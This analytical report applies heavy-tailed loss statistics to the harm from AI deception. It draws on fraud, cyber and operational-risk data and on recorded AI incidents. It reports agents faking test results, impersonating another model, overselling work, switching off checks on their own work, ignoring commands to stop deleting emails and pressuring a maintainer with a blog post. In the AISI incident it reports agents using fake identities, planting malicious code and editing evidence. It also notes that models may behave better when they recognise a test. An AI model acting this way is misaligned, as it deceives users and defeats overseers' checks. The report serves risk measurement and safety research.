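*Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, by Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, examines what such results mean for risk management. LDA, the loss distribution approach, is the two-distribution method that banks have long used. A single line of business with an infinite mean loss makes the whole bank's expected loss infinite. Estimates of rare losses also become very sensitive to α. One loss in 1,000 exceeds about 316 times the smallest loss at α = 1.2, and about 19,300 times at α = 0.7. A bank would therefore need about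 61 times as much capital to cover a loss this rare at α = 0.7 as at α = 1.2.

Chen and Wang agree that the money in the world is finite, but argue that infinite-mean models often fit recorded losses better than finite-mean models do. Assuming a maximum loss would make the mean finite, but Weitzman's objection to doing this for climate damage also applies here.

The evidence for infinite means is also statistically uncertain. Only two of Moscadelli's eight tail-index estimates were statistically significantly below 1, so the other lines of business could have finite means. Lognormal losses, which have a finite mean, could also be mistaken for Pareto losses with an infinite mean, since at σ = 4 their effective tail index is about 0.93 for 1,000 losses.

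The choice between the two distributions matters most for losses larger than any on record. The lognormal fitted to ACFE's quartiles puts 17.8% of frauds above $1 million and 2.5% above $12.7 million, and a Pareto tail with α = 0.77 passes through the same two points. But the share of frauds above $1 billion is one in 11,000 under the lognormal and about one in 1,200 under the Pareto. The mean loss is $2.1 million under the lognormal and infinite under the Pareto. A record of 2,402 frauds should contain about two losses above $1 billion under the Pareto and probably none under the lognormal, but ACFE's adjustment conceals losses that large.

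### Cyber incidents

Estimates for cyber incidents are at least as extreme. Chen and Wang cite work by Eling and Wirfs (2019) and Eling and Schnell (2020) that puts the tail index of cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* had earlier found an index of about 0.7 for identity thefts.

These similar figures use different units. The identity-theft estimate is based on the number of stolen identities, and the cost of a breach may not rise in proportion to that number. If cost grows as (identities)^b, the tail index of cost is α/b, where α is the index for identities. With b = 0.5, a breach 100 times as large costs ten times as much, and an index of 0.7 for identities becomes 1.4 for dollars, which makes the mean cost finite. Cyber losses in dollars need no such conversion, so they are better evidence about severity as a company would measure it.

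Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Cyber Risk Taxonomies*, used dollar losses of companies in the United States and elsewhere from Advisen, a commercial database. They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to losses above a high threshold. They describe an infinite mean as typical of cyber losses, and they had to adapt the usual forecast tests, which require a finite mean.

Their main question was whether the type of a cyber incident helps predict its severity. They fitted models to five years of data at a time and forecast the following year's losses. Models that used the standard classifications often did no better than models with random categories or none. The types were more useful for predicting how often incidents happen. The tests may explain part of the failure on severity, since simulations showed that they can miss real differences.

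If AI deceptions are similar, sorting them into types such as false test reports and invented sources would help a developer forecast how many will occur but not how much harm the worst ones will do. That would support premise 3, because separate rates for each type would still leave severity unexplained. But the categories in a cyber database may carry little information about what was at stake, and a developer could instead classify deceptions by the agent's permissions or the value of its task.

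The table sets these estimates beside two others from Chen and Wang's survey.

| Losses | Tail index α | Largest event's average share after very many events, if the fit is exact |
|---|---|---|
| Detected misstatements in company accounts | 0.65 | at least 35% |
| Bank operational losses, by line of business | 0.7–1.2 | at least 30% at α = 0.7, near zero at 1 or above |
| Cyber losses | 0.6–0.7 | at least 30–40% |
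| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6–0.7 | at least 30–40% |
| Most major damage insurance, default values in a Swiss solvency test | 1–2 | near zero |

Chen and Wang chose most of their examples to show that infinite-mean models have practical uses, so the low values in the table don't show that most kinds of loss have an index below 1. They note that returns on financial assets typically have a finite mean. An analyst who knew nothing else about AI deception could not take 0.65 as its likely index.

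### What carries over to AI deception

In ACFE's data, the median loss is $50,000 for frauds by ordinary employees and $475,000 for frauds by owners and executives. This link between authority and loss probably carries over to AI agents, because it depends more on access than on human psychology. A company that gives an agent an executive's permissions exposes itself to losses as large as an executive could cause, even if the agent has none of an executive's reasons to steal.

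Letting one party both act and keep the records is probably dangerous with AI agents too. In August 1994, Barings' internal auditors recommended taking several record-keeping duties away from Leeson, but he kept them all. An AI agent that changes a database and writes the only report of the change has a similar opportunity to hide a failure.

Detection times are harder to apply to AI. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of ACFE's cases, and more than half of the tips came from employees. An agent that works alone has no colleagues to become suspicious, but a company can log and review its actions far more closely than a person's. The 12 months a typical fraud lasts is therefore a poor estimate of how long an AI deception would stay hidden.

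Motives also differ. ACFE counts only frauds committed for personal enrichment, in which the victim's loss is often close to what the thief takes. An agent that conceals a failed backup may gain nothing while the company using it loses $50 million. Human fraudsters also risk punishment (employers dismissed 68% of those in ACFE's cases), and fear of being caught may keep many frauds small. In the model by Cheynel and colleagues, that fear fades as a manager keeps escaping detection. An agent with no memory of earlier sessions couldn't learn from its own successes in this way, but training that rewarded undetected deception might teach something similar to every copy at once.

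Human fraudsters are few and mostly act separately, whereas the many copies of one AI model may share a flaw. Cyber incidents are a better comparison in this respect, since one software flaw can expose many companies. But Malavasi and colleagues treat the losses as independent and measure them company by company. A flaw that cost 1,000 companies $1 million each would count as 1,000 moderate losses in such an analysis, but as a single $1 billion event under the definition used here. Severity per event could therefore have a heavier tail than severity per company.

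Missing cases could push the estimates the other way, making the tail look heavier than it is. Companies may miss small losses or choose not to disclose them, while a loss that ruins a bank is hard to keep out of the records. Suppose the true tail index is 1.15 and the chance that a loss is recorded grows as the square root of its size, so that a loss ten times as large is about three times as likely to appear. The recorded losses would then have an index of 0.65, and their mean would look infinite even though the true mean is finite. The distortion would end at sizes where nearly every loss is recorded. Undiscovered frauds add more uncertainty, because some may be trivial and others large and still growing.

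Recording thresholds also exclude most ordinary cases. Under the Basel Committee's €20,000 threshold, a bank would record none of the 1,000 lies that wasted $10 each in the opening example. A tail index fitted to losses above such a threshold can describe how the larger losses compare with one another, but calculating their share of total harm also requires the number and size of the smaller losses.

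## What recorded AI deceptions show about severity

Researchers have recently begun collecting cases of AI systems deceiving people in real use. These records are a more direct test of premise 1 than human fraud is, but they rarely include how much harm each deception did. The researchers grade cases by how convincing the evidence is, how blatant the behaviour was or how hard it would have been to catch, and a case can rank high on all of these without doing much harm.

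### Incidents that users posted on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience searched X for posts that named an AI system, contained words suggesting scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a chat. From October 2025 to March 2026, the search returned about 3.4 million posts. A cheap language model discarded 95% of them, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9. The team kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same incident, leaving 698 incidents.

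| Score | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 516 |
| 6 | 152 |
| 7 | 29 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

The scoring seems reasonably consistent. On a test set of 52 posts, Opus 4.6's scores matched the consensus of two human reviewers slightly more closely than the reviewers' scores matched each other.

The 698 incidents include open disobedience as well as deception, because the team counted behaviour that was either covert or at odds with what the user wanted. In the most widely shared case, an agent openly deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring repeated commands to stop.

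The deceptions mostly involved faked work. One AI invented results for trading-strategy tests it had never run. Another failed to start Claude Opus as its user had asked, then pretended to be Opus for seven hours. Over several months, the chatbot Grok described review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist.

### From scores to a tail index

Suppose that each extra point on the scale means k times as much harm. In a Pareto tail, raising the severity by a factor of k divides the number of events above it by k^α, so

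α = ln(Nₛ/Nₛ₊₁) / ln k

where Nₛ is the number of incidents that scored s or higher. There were 698 incidents at 5 or higher, 182 at 6 or higher, 30 at 7 or higher and one at 8. The table shows the tail indices these counts imply for three values of k, and how much of the total harm the worst incidents would cause.

| Harm per extra point | α from 5 to 6 | α from 6 to 7 | α from 7 to 8 | Share of harm from the worst seven incidents (1%) | Share from the single worst |
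|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 3% | 0.8% |
| 10 times | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 27% | 17% |
| 100 times | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 81% | 77% |

The worst incidents add little to the total harm if the factor k is 2, but a single incident causes most of it if k is 100. The data are the same in every row, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed value of k.

In each row α rises with the score. If every point multiplies harm by the same factor, the tail gets thinner toward the top, as a lognormal tail does. With unequal factors, α could be constant. It would be 1 throughout if the step from 5 to 6 multiplied harm by 3.8, the step from 6 to 7 by 6.1, and the step from 7 to 8 by 30. With factors of 2.0, 2.5 and 5.5, it would be 2 throughout. The last α also depends on a single incident that scored 8. If three of the top 30 incidents had scored 8 instead of one, the last α in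 the tenfold row would fall from 1.5 to 1.0.

Better knowledge of k wouldn't be enough, because the score rates the strength and credibility of the evidence as well as the seriousness of the behaviour. A score of 5 can mean a minor deception with a clear transcript or a more serious one with partial evidence. The model is instructed to give a post without a transcript a 0, however alarming the story. Shaffer Shane and colleagues intended the scores to help decide what to investigate first, and they warn against reading them as an absolute measure of severity.

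The only incident to score 8 shows the difference. After a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected a change proposed by an agent, the agent published a blog post accusing the maintainer of prejudice. This attempt at manipulation was strategic and well documented, but it directly harmed only one person's reputation. Another incident, in which Claude Code deleted a company's entire production system, including two and a half years of student submissions, scored 7 at most.

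The same instructions included a separate rating of harm, which avoids mixing in credibility. The levels are based on the response the harm required, with low for routine correction and medium for work beyond standard procedures. The top level is for global and irrecoverable harm. This rating is closer to severity as defined here, but its levels only rank harms. Nobody has said how many times worse "high" is than "medium", so the calculation above would have the same problem.

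The harm scale also fails to separate the most severe harms. It defines seven levels, but the model's answer format allows only five labels, the highest being "very high". A global catastrophe would have received the same label as harm to a large population, and a study of tails most needs detail at this end of the scale.

### The harms behind the scores

The damage varied widely between incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues judged most of the harms to be limited, mild or easy to reverse, because agents mostly work with code and data that people can restore from backups. There were exceptions. An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency token's funds sent about $270,000 worth of tokens to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that, and the token's price fell by 60%. Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt a software environment, causing a 13-hour outage. A lawsuit alleges that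 a chatbot encouraged a user's paranoid delusions and links those conversations to a murder-suicide.

If a typical faked test result wastes $25 of a programmer's time, the loss of $270,000 is more than 10,000 times as large. We would expect a range this wide if Premise 1 were true. But the range alone doesn't establish a heavy tail, which depends on how the number of cases falls as the harm increases, and these examples don't include that count.

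It is also unclear whether the worst cases were deceptions. The team says the more severe harms are hard to attribute to scheming, since an agent that misunderstood its instructions or didn't foresee the result could have done the same damage. In the token case, a person appears to have manipulated the agent. If the worst cases were errors, they don't count toward the harm from deception, and the remaining cases are mostly faked work whose harm is unknown. For example, the invented trading results may have cost nothing, or a lot of money if someone traded on them.

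### Incidents graded by how hard they were to catch

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a shorter, more selective list of 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. It excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR is an independent organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Eighteen of the cases come from its own tests, 21 from Anthropic's published reports on its models, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

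METR grades each incident on two scales in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal evidence. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the top tier, the agent would be resisting an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down.

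Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of these incidents. This is reassuring only where someone runs such monitoring.

These grades help indicate how long a deception might stay hidden. If harm keeps growing while a deception is hidden, those that survive a second look are the most likely to cause very large harm. Five out of 44 is 11%, which would be worrying if the list were representative.

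The list of incidents is almost certainly not representative. METR found more than 100 cases of cheating in its own tests and listed the 18 that seemed most interesting. If none of the others could have fooled a careful user, including them would lower the share that could have from 11% to 4% or less. Nearly half the listed incidents come from Anthropic, which may reflect how much it publishes more than how its models behave. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

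### Severe cases in ordinary coding sessions

Studying complete records of ordinary use avoids the bias of picking interesting cases. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents, including those in which nothing went wrong. More than half came from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions by open-source developers, and the rest came from Transluce's own work.

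Claude Opus 5 judged each session for two behaviours, overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells when its statements would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better tested than the evidence shows. Monitor evasion is weakening a check on its own work without permission, for example by switching off a test. Whenever Opus 5 rated a case severe, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued as strongly as it could that the behaviour was absent, then decided whether to overturn the verdict.

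| Severe behaviour | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

The public rates correspond to about 86 sessions with severe overselling and 95 with severe monitor evasion. Both behaviours were far rarer in the organisation's own sessions. The two groups used different models for different tasks, so the cause of the gap is unclear, but it shows how much a deception rate can depend on who is using the agents.

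A single user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, and without that user the rate would be closer to 1%. Transluce suggests that this user's sessions may have contained unusually explicit rules about code review, which gave the agent more rules to break. If the agent kept breaking the same rules for the same reason, more than 40 of these sessions could belong to one event as defined here.

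Monitor evasion isn't always deceptive either, since a session counts even if the agent told the user that it had skipped a check. Overselling fits the definition of a deceptive act better, because it requires a misleading claim when the agent could easily have given an accurate one.

"Severe" can refer to the agent's conduct or to its consequences. In one case, a broken tool returned blank answers to 16 questions an agent had tried to ask its user. The agent invented an answer to each one and saved them as the user's decisions. The case counts as severe because the fabrication was blatant, although the user soon noticed and the file was easy to revert. An agent that falsely reported a safe update after destroying a live database would get the same label. A yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a $100 problem from a $50 million one, so the 86 severe cases of overselling can't be used to estimate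 α.

At this rate, severe overselling would add $18 to the expected cost of every public session if each case cost $1,000 on average. Developers who run several sessions a day would probably notice losses of that size, so most severe cases presumably cost much less.

The harm may also happen after the session ends. Transluce often couldn't tell how much a skipped test mattered without seeing the rest of the code. It called a case severe only when the transcript contained strong evidence, which reduced false alarms but left out any damage that appeared later. Lies by omission were harder to detect than false statements because finding them required checking the entire session.

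### An attempted attack that did no harm

The most alarming recent case caused no known harm. On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents working on a cybersecurity challenge had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

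In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The 8% rate of affected runs therefore doesn't apply to ordinary use.

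In a record of losses, this incident would have a severity of zero. That understates the danger, because in several cases only people's vigilance narrowly prevented harm. Suppose that one such attempt in 20 succeeds and that a success costs $100 million. The expected harm is $5 million per attempt, but there is a 60% chance that the first ten attempts all fail and the record shows no losses. Near misses like this one need a separate estimate of the harm they could have caused, though that estimate is much less certain than the size of a loss that has already occurred.

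Most of the 19 actions also belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they weren't independent events. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Anyone fitting a severity distribution to these actions would have far fewer than 19 independent cases.

### Fewer incidents per use, but larger losses

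Trout and colleagues report that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025. They compare an incident index, which combines public databases, companies' safety disclosures and lawsuits, with a usage index, which combines daily messages, business spending on AI models and the number of tokens (pieces of text) that models process. Incidents quadrupled over the two years, while usage grew about 20-fold, or about 350% a year.

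The result held up in sensitivity tests, but Trout and colleagues say the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. They also say the indices combine very different things. The indices count misuse by people as well as harmful output, so they don't measure the rate of deception. Part of the fall could also come from measuring usage in tokens. An agent that processes ten times as many tokens to do the same task lowers the number of incidents per token without becoming any safer.

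Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that incidents on X rose from 65 in the first month of their study to 319 in the last, although the number of posts that passed the first filter grew only by a factor of 1.7. This doesn't contradict the falling rate, because they didn't measure how much people used the agents. The rise could reflect more use, more worrying behaviour or users getting better at documenting it.

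While the rate fell, the largest losses seem to have grown. For 2022, Trout and colleagues give the example of an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. For 2025, they cite a lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a solar company that says false claims in Google's AI search results cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. They expect some wrongful death suits to settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each.

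More incidents alone would make the worst one larger. If incidents doubled in each of the three years from 2022 to 2025, there would be eight times as many, and even at α = 0.7 the typical worst one would grow only about 20-fold. The difference between a refund and tens of millions of dollars is far greater. It could mean that people now use AI where more is at stake, which is also why Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect the same behaviour to do more harm in future. But these are examples the authors chose, not the largest loss in each year. The later figures are also legal claims, and the chatbot and the search engine may have made mistakes rather than deceived anyone.

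If the trends are real, they affect premise 3. After an 80% fall in incidents per unit of use, expected harm per unit of use would be unchanged if mean severity became five times as high, and greater if severity rose by more than that. Nobody has measured mean severity in both years, so we don't know whether expected harm per unit of use rose or fell. Trout and colleagues say only that losses could become heavy-tailed if developers and insurers make little effort to control the worst risks.

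### Deceptions that never reach the records

How people learn of a deception affects which severities appear in the records. Many incident databases rely on news reports, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect to favour cases that are new, emotional or clearly harmful, such as deaths. Dramatic cases can get coverage even when they cause no harm, as with Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, about the UK institute's incident. A false test report that wastes an afternoon rarely makes the news. The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents that Shaffer Shane's team found on X.

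Attention on X doesn't follow severity closely either. Of the 895 posts, 112 were about the agent that deleted or archived hundreds of emails, and eight were about the deletion of two and a half years of student submissions. Incidents that nobody posted about are missing. Many X users work in technology, so coding agents probably appear too often compared with agents in hospitals or schools. Some of the most expensive deceptions would happen inside companies, where confidentiality rules may prevent employees from sharing transcripts.

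A deception that succeeds completely leaves nothing to report. This biases the records in the opposite direction from news coverage if the largest deceptions are also the best hidden. Suppose that the chance of publicity rises as (severity)^b and the chance of discovery falls as (severity)^(−c). The recorded tail index is then

α − b + c

If b and c are equal, the two biases cancel. If they differ by 0.3, a recorded index of 1.2 could come from a true index of 0.9, which has an infinite mean, or 1.5, which has a finite mean. There are no good estimates of b or c for AI deception, so even a large record with exact dollar amounts would leave the tail uncertain.

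Records of new systems also miss deceptions that take a long time to discover. Suppose an agent released at the start of the five-month study on X deceived people at a steady rate. By the end of the study, people would have found about 91% of its deceptions if discovery took two weeks on average, but about 18% if it took a year. If hidden harm grows with time, the missing cases include those in which it would grow for longest.

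Insurance claims could fill some of these gaps, because they state losses in dollars and insurers know how many customers had no loss. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database that combines public incidents with insurers' private records. They want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents, as US securities rules do for cyberattacks. They also suggest an anonymous, voluntary reporting system, like the one NASA runs for aviation, which could collect near misses that never lead to a claim. Under mandatory disclosure, whether an incident becomes public would depend less on how dramatic it is, but companies can only disclose deceptions they have discovered.

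## What a sample of incidents can reveal about the worst cases

Even if we knew exactly how much harm every recorded deception caused, the worst kinds would probably be missing from the record because they are so rare. Statistical methods can extrapolate beyond the largest recorded event, and AI researchers now forecast rare behaviour from ordinary tests. Both depend on an assumption about how the tail continues beyond the data.

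### Why past averages are usually too low

Suppose severities follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1 and a minimum of $1,000. The mean is $11,000, but 93% of events do less harm than that, because a few enormous events account for much of the mean. Most records contain too few of these events, so their averages are too low. The table shows the median average for records of different lengths.

| Number of events | Typical average, α = 1.5 | Typical average, α = 1.1 |
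|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2,700 | $4,900 |
| 1,000 | $2,900 | $6,100 |
| 1 million | $2,990 | $8,400 |
| True mean | $3,000 | $11,000 |

The average is statistically unbiased, since a few records contain a gigantic event and overshoot the mean by enough to balance all those that fall short. But a company has only one record, and for α between 1 and 2, the chance that a long record's average is below the true mean approaches 1/α, which is 67% at α = 1.5 and 91% at α = 1.1.

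When the tail index α is close to 1, the sample mean becomes more reliable only very slowly as data are added. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) considers α ≈ 1.13, which corresponds to 20% of cases accounting for 80% of the total. About 10¹⁴ observations are then needed to estimate the mean as reliably as 30 observations would for a normal distribution. The paper recommends studying other quantities instead of the mean, such as α itself.

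### When a test finds nothing

If a behaviour has probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n runs without a case, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Suppose a company finds no concealed backup failures in 30 million runs. The upper bound on the failure rate is then one in 10 million, which allows about 100 failures in a billion runs. If each failure cost $50 million, the harm would total $5 billion, or $5 per run. The clean record therefore can't rule out an expected loss that large, which might be more than the company earns from a run.

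The bound also assumes that the company would recognise every case. If its monitors catch only one concealed failure in ten, the bound rises to 30/n, or 1,000 cases in a billion runs.

OpenAI researchers tried to make pre-release tests resemble real use by having an unreleased model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They set a detection threshold of about 0.003% for new kinds of misbehaviour. A behaviour just below that threshold could occur almost 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

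Realistic tests matter especially for deception, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, and mislabelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. If a model deceives people only when it believes the situation is real, applying the rule of three to results from tests it recognises cannot bound its rate of deception in deployment.

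### Estimating the tail index

When a record does contain severe cases, the simplest way to estimate α is the Hill estimator. The analyst picks a threshold u, takes the k losses above it, and calculates

α̂ = k / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(xₖ/u)]

Suppose five losses exceed $1 million: $1.2 million, $1.5 million, $2 million, $4 million and $20 million. The natural logarithms of their ratios to the threshold add up to 5.66, so the Hill estimate of the tail index is 5/5.66, or 0.88. Its standard error is roughly 0.88/√5, or 0.39, which gives a 95% range from about 0.1 to 1.7. The mean is finite only if the index is above 1, so the true mean could be finite or infinite.

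For an estimated tail exponent of 1.2, fifty losses would narrow the range only to between about 0.87, where the mean is infinite, and 1.53, where the worst 1% of events cause only about 20% of the harm. Reducing the margin to 0.1 either way would take about 550 losses above the threshold. If only the worst 5% of events followed a Pareto tail, the record would need about 11,000 events.

Estimates from small samples also tend to make the tail look too thin. On average, the Hill estimator gives k/(k − 1) times the true α, which is 25% too high with five losses. *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents* (2012) adds that uncertainty about α makes extreme events more likely. If α is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, the chance that an event exceeds 1,000 times the minimum is about one in 7,800. Using the average value of 1.5 would give one in 31,600.

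Some common methods of estimating the tail index are much worse than others. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) generated 10,000 values with a true tail index of 1.5. (The paper reports the exponent of the probability density, which is one higher.) Fitting a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes gave an index of about 0.4, which would imply an infinite mean. The Hill estimator gave 1.50.

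The Hill estimator assumes a Pareto tail, whereas a generalized Pareto fit also allows thinner ones. For an amount w above the threshold, it uses

P(X > u + w, given X > u) = (1 + ξw/s)^(−1/ξ)

where s sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is Pareto-like with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−w/s), and if ξ is negative, severity has an upper limit. A theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan shows that this formula approximates the tail of a large class of distributions above a high enough threshold, so the analyst doesn't have to model the trivial events. But estimating two numbers takes more data than estimating one. With 50 losses and an estimated ξ of 0.8, the 95% range for α runs from about 0.8 to 3.3.

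### Why a few dozen cases can't settle the shape

A fitting method will produce a tail index for any data, including data with no Pareto tail. Clauset and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the threshold and the index, then checking whether the data differ from the fitted power law by more than chance would explain. If they don't, the next step is to compare the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal.

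The comparison uses a likelihood ratio. The analyst fits both distributions to the recorded losses, calculates the logarithm of the losses' likelihood under each fit, and subtracts one result from the other. *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) explains that a difference near zero means the data can't distinguish the two models, and that a further test shows whether a larger difference could be due to chance. *Are human interactivity times lognormal?* (2016) notes that the data Clauset and colleagues examined did not clearly distinguish power laws from lognormals.

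The lognormal and Pareto distributions fitted earlier to occupational fraud show why. Suppose a record contains 50 frauds above $1 million.

| Losses above | Expected number, lognormal (σ = 2.45) | Expected number, Pareto (α = 0.77) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| $100 million | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| $1 billion | 0.03 | 0.2 |

A record with one loss above $100 million would fit either the lognormal or the Pareto distribution. With 5,000 frauds above $1 million, the lognormal would predict about three above $1 billion and the Pareto about 24, so the analyst could tell them apart. Records of AI deception that include dollar amounts are far smaller.

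### Correcting the mean when harm has a limit

An estimated α below 1 implies an infinite mean, but actual harm always has some limit. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a way to use both facts. Let L be the smallest possible harm and H the largest. They first convert each recorded harm y into

z = L − H · ln((H − y)/(H − L))

For harms far below H, z is almost equal to y, so the recorded data barely change. As y approaches H, z grows without limit. The analyst can then fit a generalized Pareto tail to the z values and convert the result back into a finite mean for y. Taleb and Cirillo call this the shadow mean, because it isn't directly visible in the data. Above a threshold u, it is

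u + (H − u) · eʳ · r^α · Γ(1 − α, r), where r = αs/H

and Γ(1 − α, r) is the upper incomplete gamma function, which software can calculate.

Suppose losses start at $1 million, follow a Pareto pattern with α = 0.8, and are capped at $100 billion. The shadow mean is about $42 million, while the average of 50 recorded losses would typically be about $12 million. Raising the cap to $1 trillion raises the shadow mean to about $69 million.

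The correction is sensitive to α, though. Fifty losses with an estimated α of 0.8 are also compatible with values of 0.6 and 1.0, and the shadow mean is about $220 million at 0.6 and $12 million at 1.0. So although the method gives a finite mean, fifty losses are too few to estimate it precisely.

It also requires a defensible value for H. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) uses the world's population as the limit on deaths from a pandemic. For AI deception, a company's value might limit its owners' losses, but not the harm to customers or the public.

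### Forecasting rare behaviour from ordinary tests

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues get around the shortage of severe incidents. They start from each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour in question.

Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assume that the highest scores follow

ln P(score > ψ) = aψ + b

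This is the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that the maximum of many random values can approach. They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to find the score that one query in n would exceed.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%.

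Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to make forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many. They compared their forecasts with those of a log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

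| Forecast | Average error, Gumbel-tail method | Average error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The misuse tests covered instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological tasks. Of the forecasts of worst-query risk, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the others must have been far off. The forecasting method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

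To study misaligned actions, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 different system prompts, which are standing instructions for a particular job, and asked it two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself or important information elsewhere, but not about deception. The small errors in worst-query risk are less impressive than they look, because some prompts in the tests had already made the misaligned answer more likely than not. In tests where none had, the average error was 0.19, against 0.28 for the log-normal method. The researchers caution that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

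The method forecasts probability, not harm, so it can rank risks wrongly. Suppose one prompt has a 1.7% chance of producing a lie that costs $100, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of producing one that costs $50 million. The expected harm is $1.70 for the first prompt and $50 for the second, but the method would rank the first as riskier. The fitted slope describes the tail of the scores, so it can't replace α in a calculation of total harm.

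### What the 2026 studies add

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) later tested the forecast's main assumption and separated the error into random noise, curvature in the tail, and rare kinds of input that the test missed. Missing these inputs makes the forecast too low. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest chance of a reply beginning with an offensive word for all eleven models tested. A test of a coding agent could likewise miss the few jobs in which the agent controls live payments.

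They address this by training the model so that its riskiest behaviour follows the fitted line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. But they acknowledge that a model could learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate elicitation probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeated questioning needs. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. The method also worked for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Small changes in a question's wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several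 orders of magnitude, so a test of one wording may miss most of the risk. The method can fail when the altered model rarely produces some of the original's failures. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a few answers then receive enormous weights, which makes the estimate unstable.

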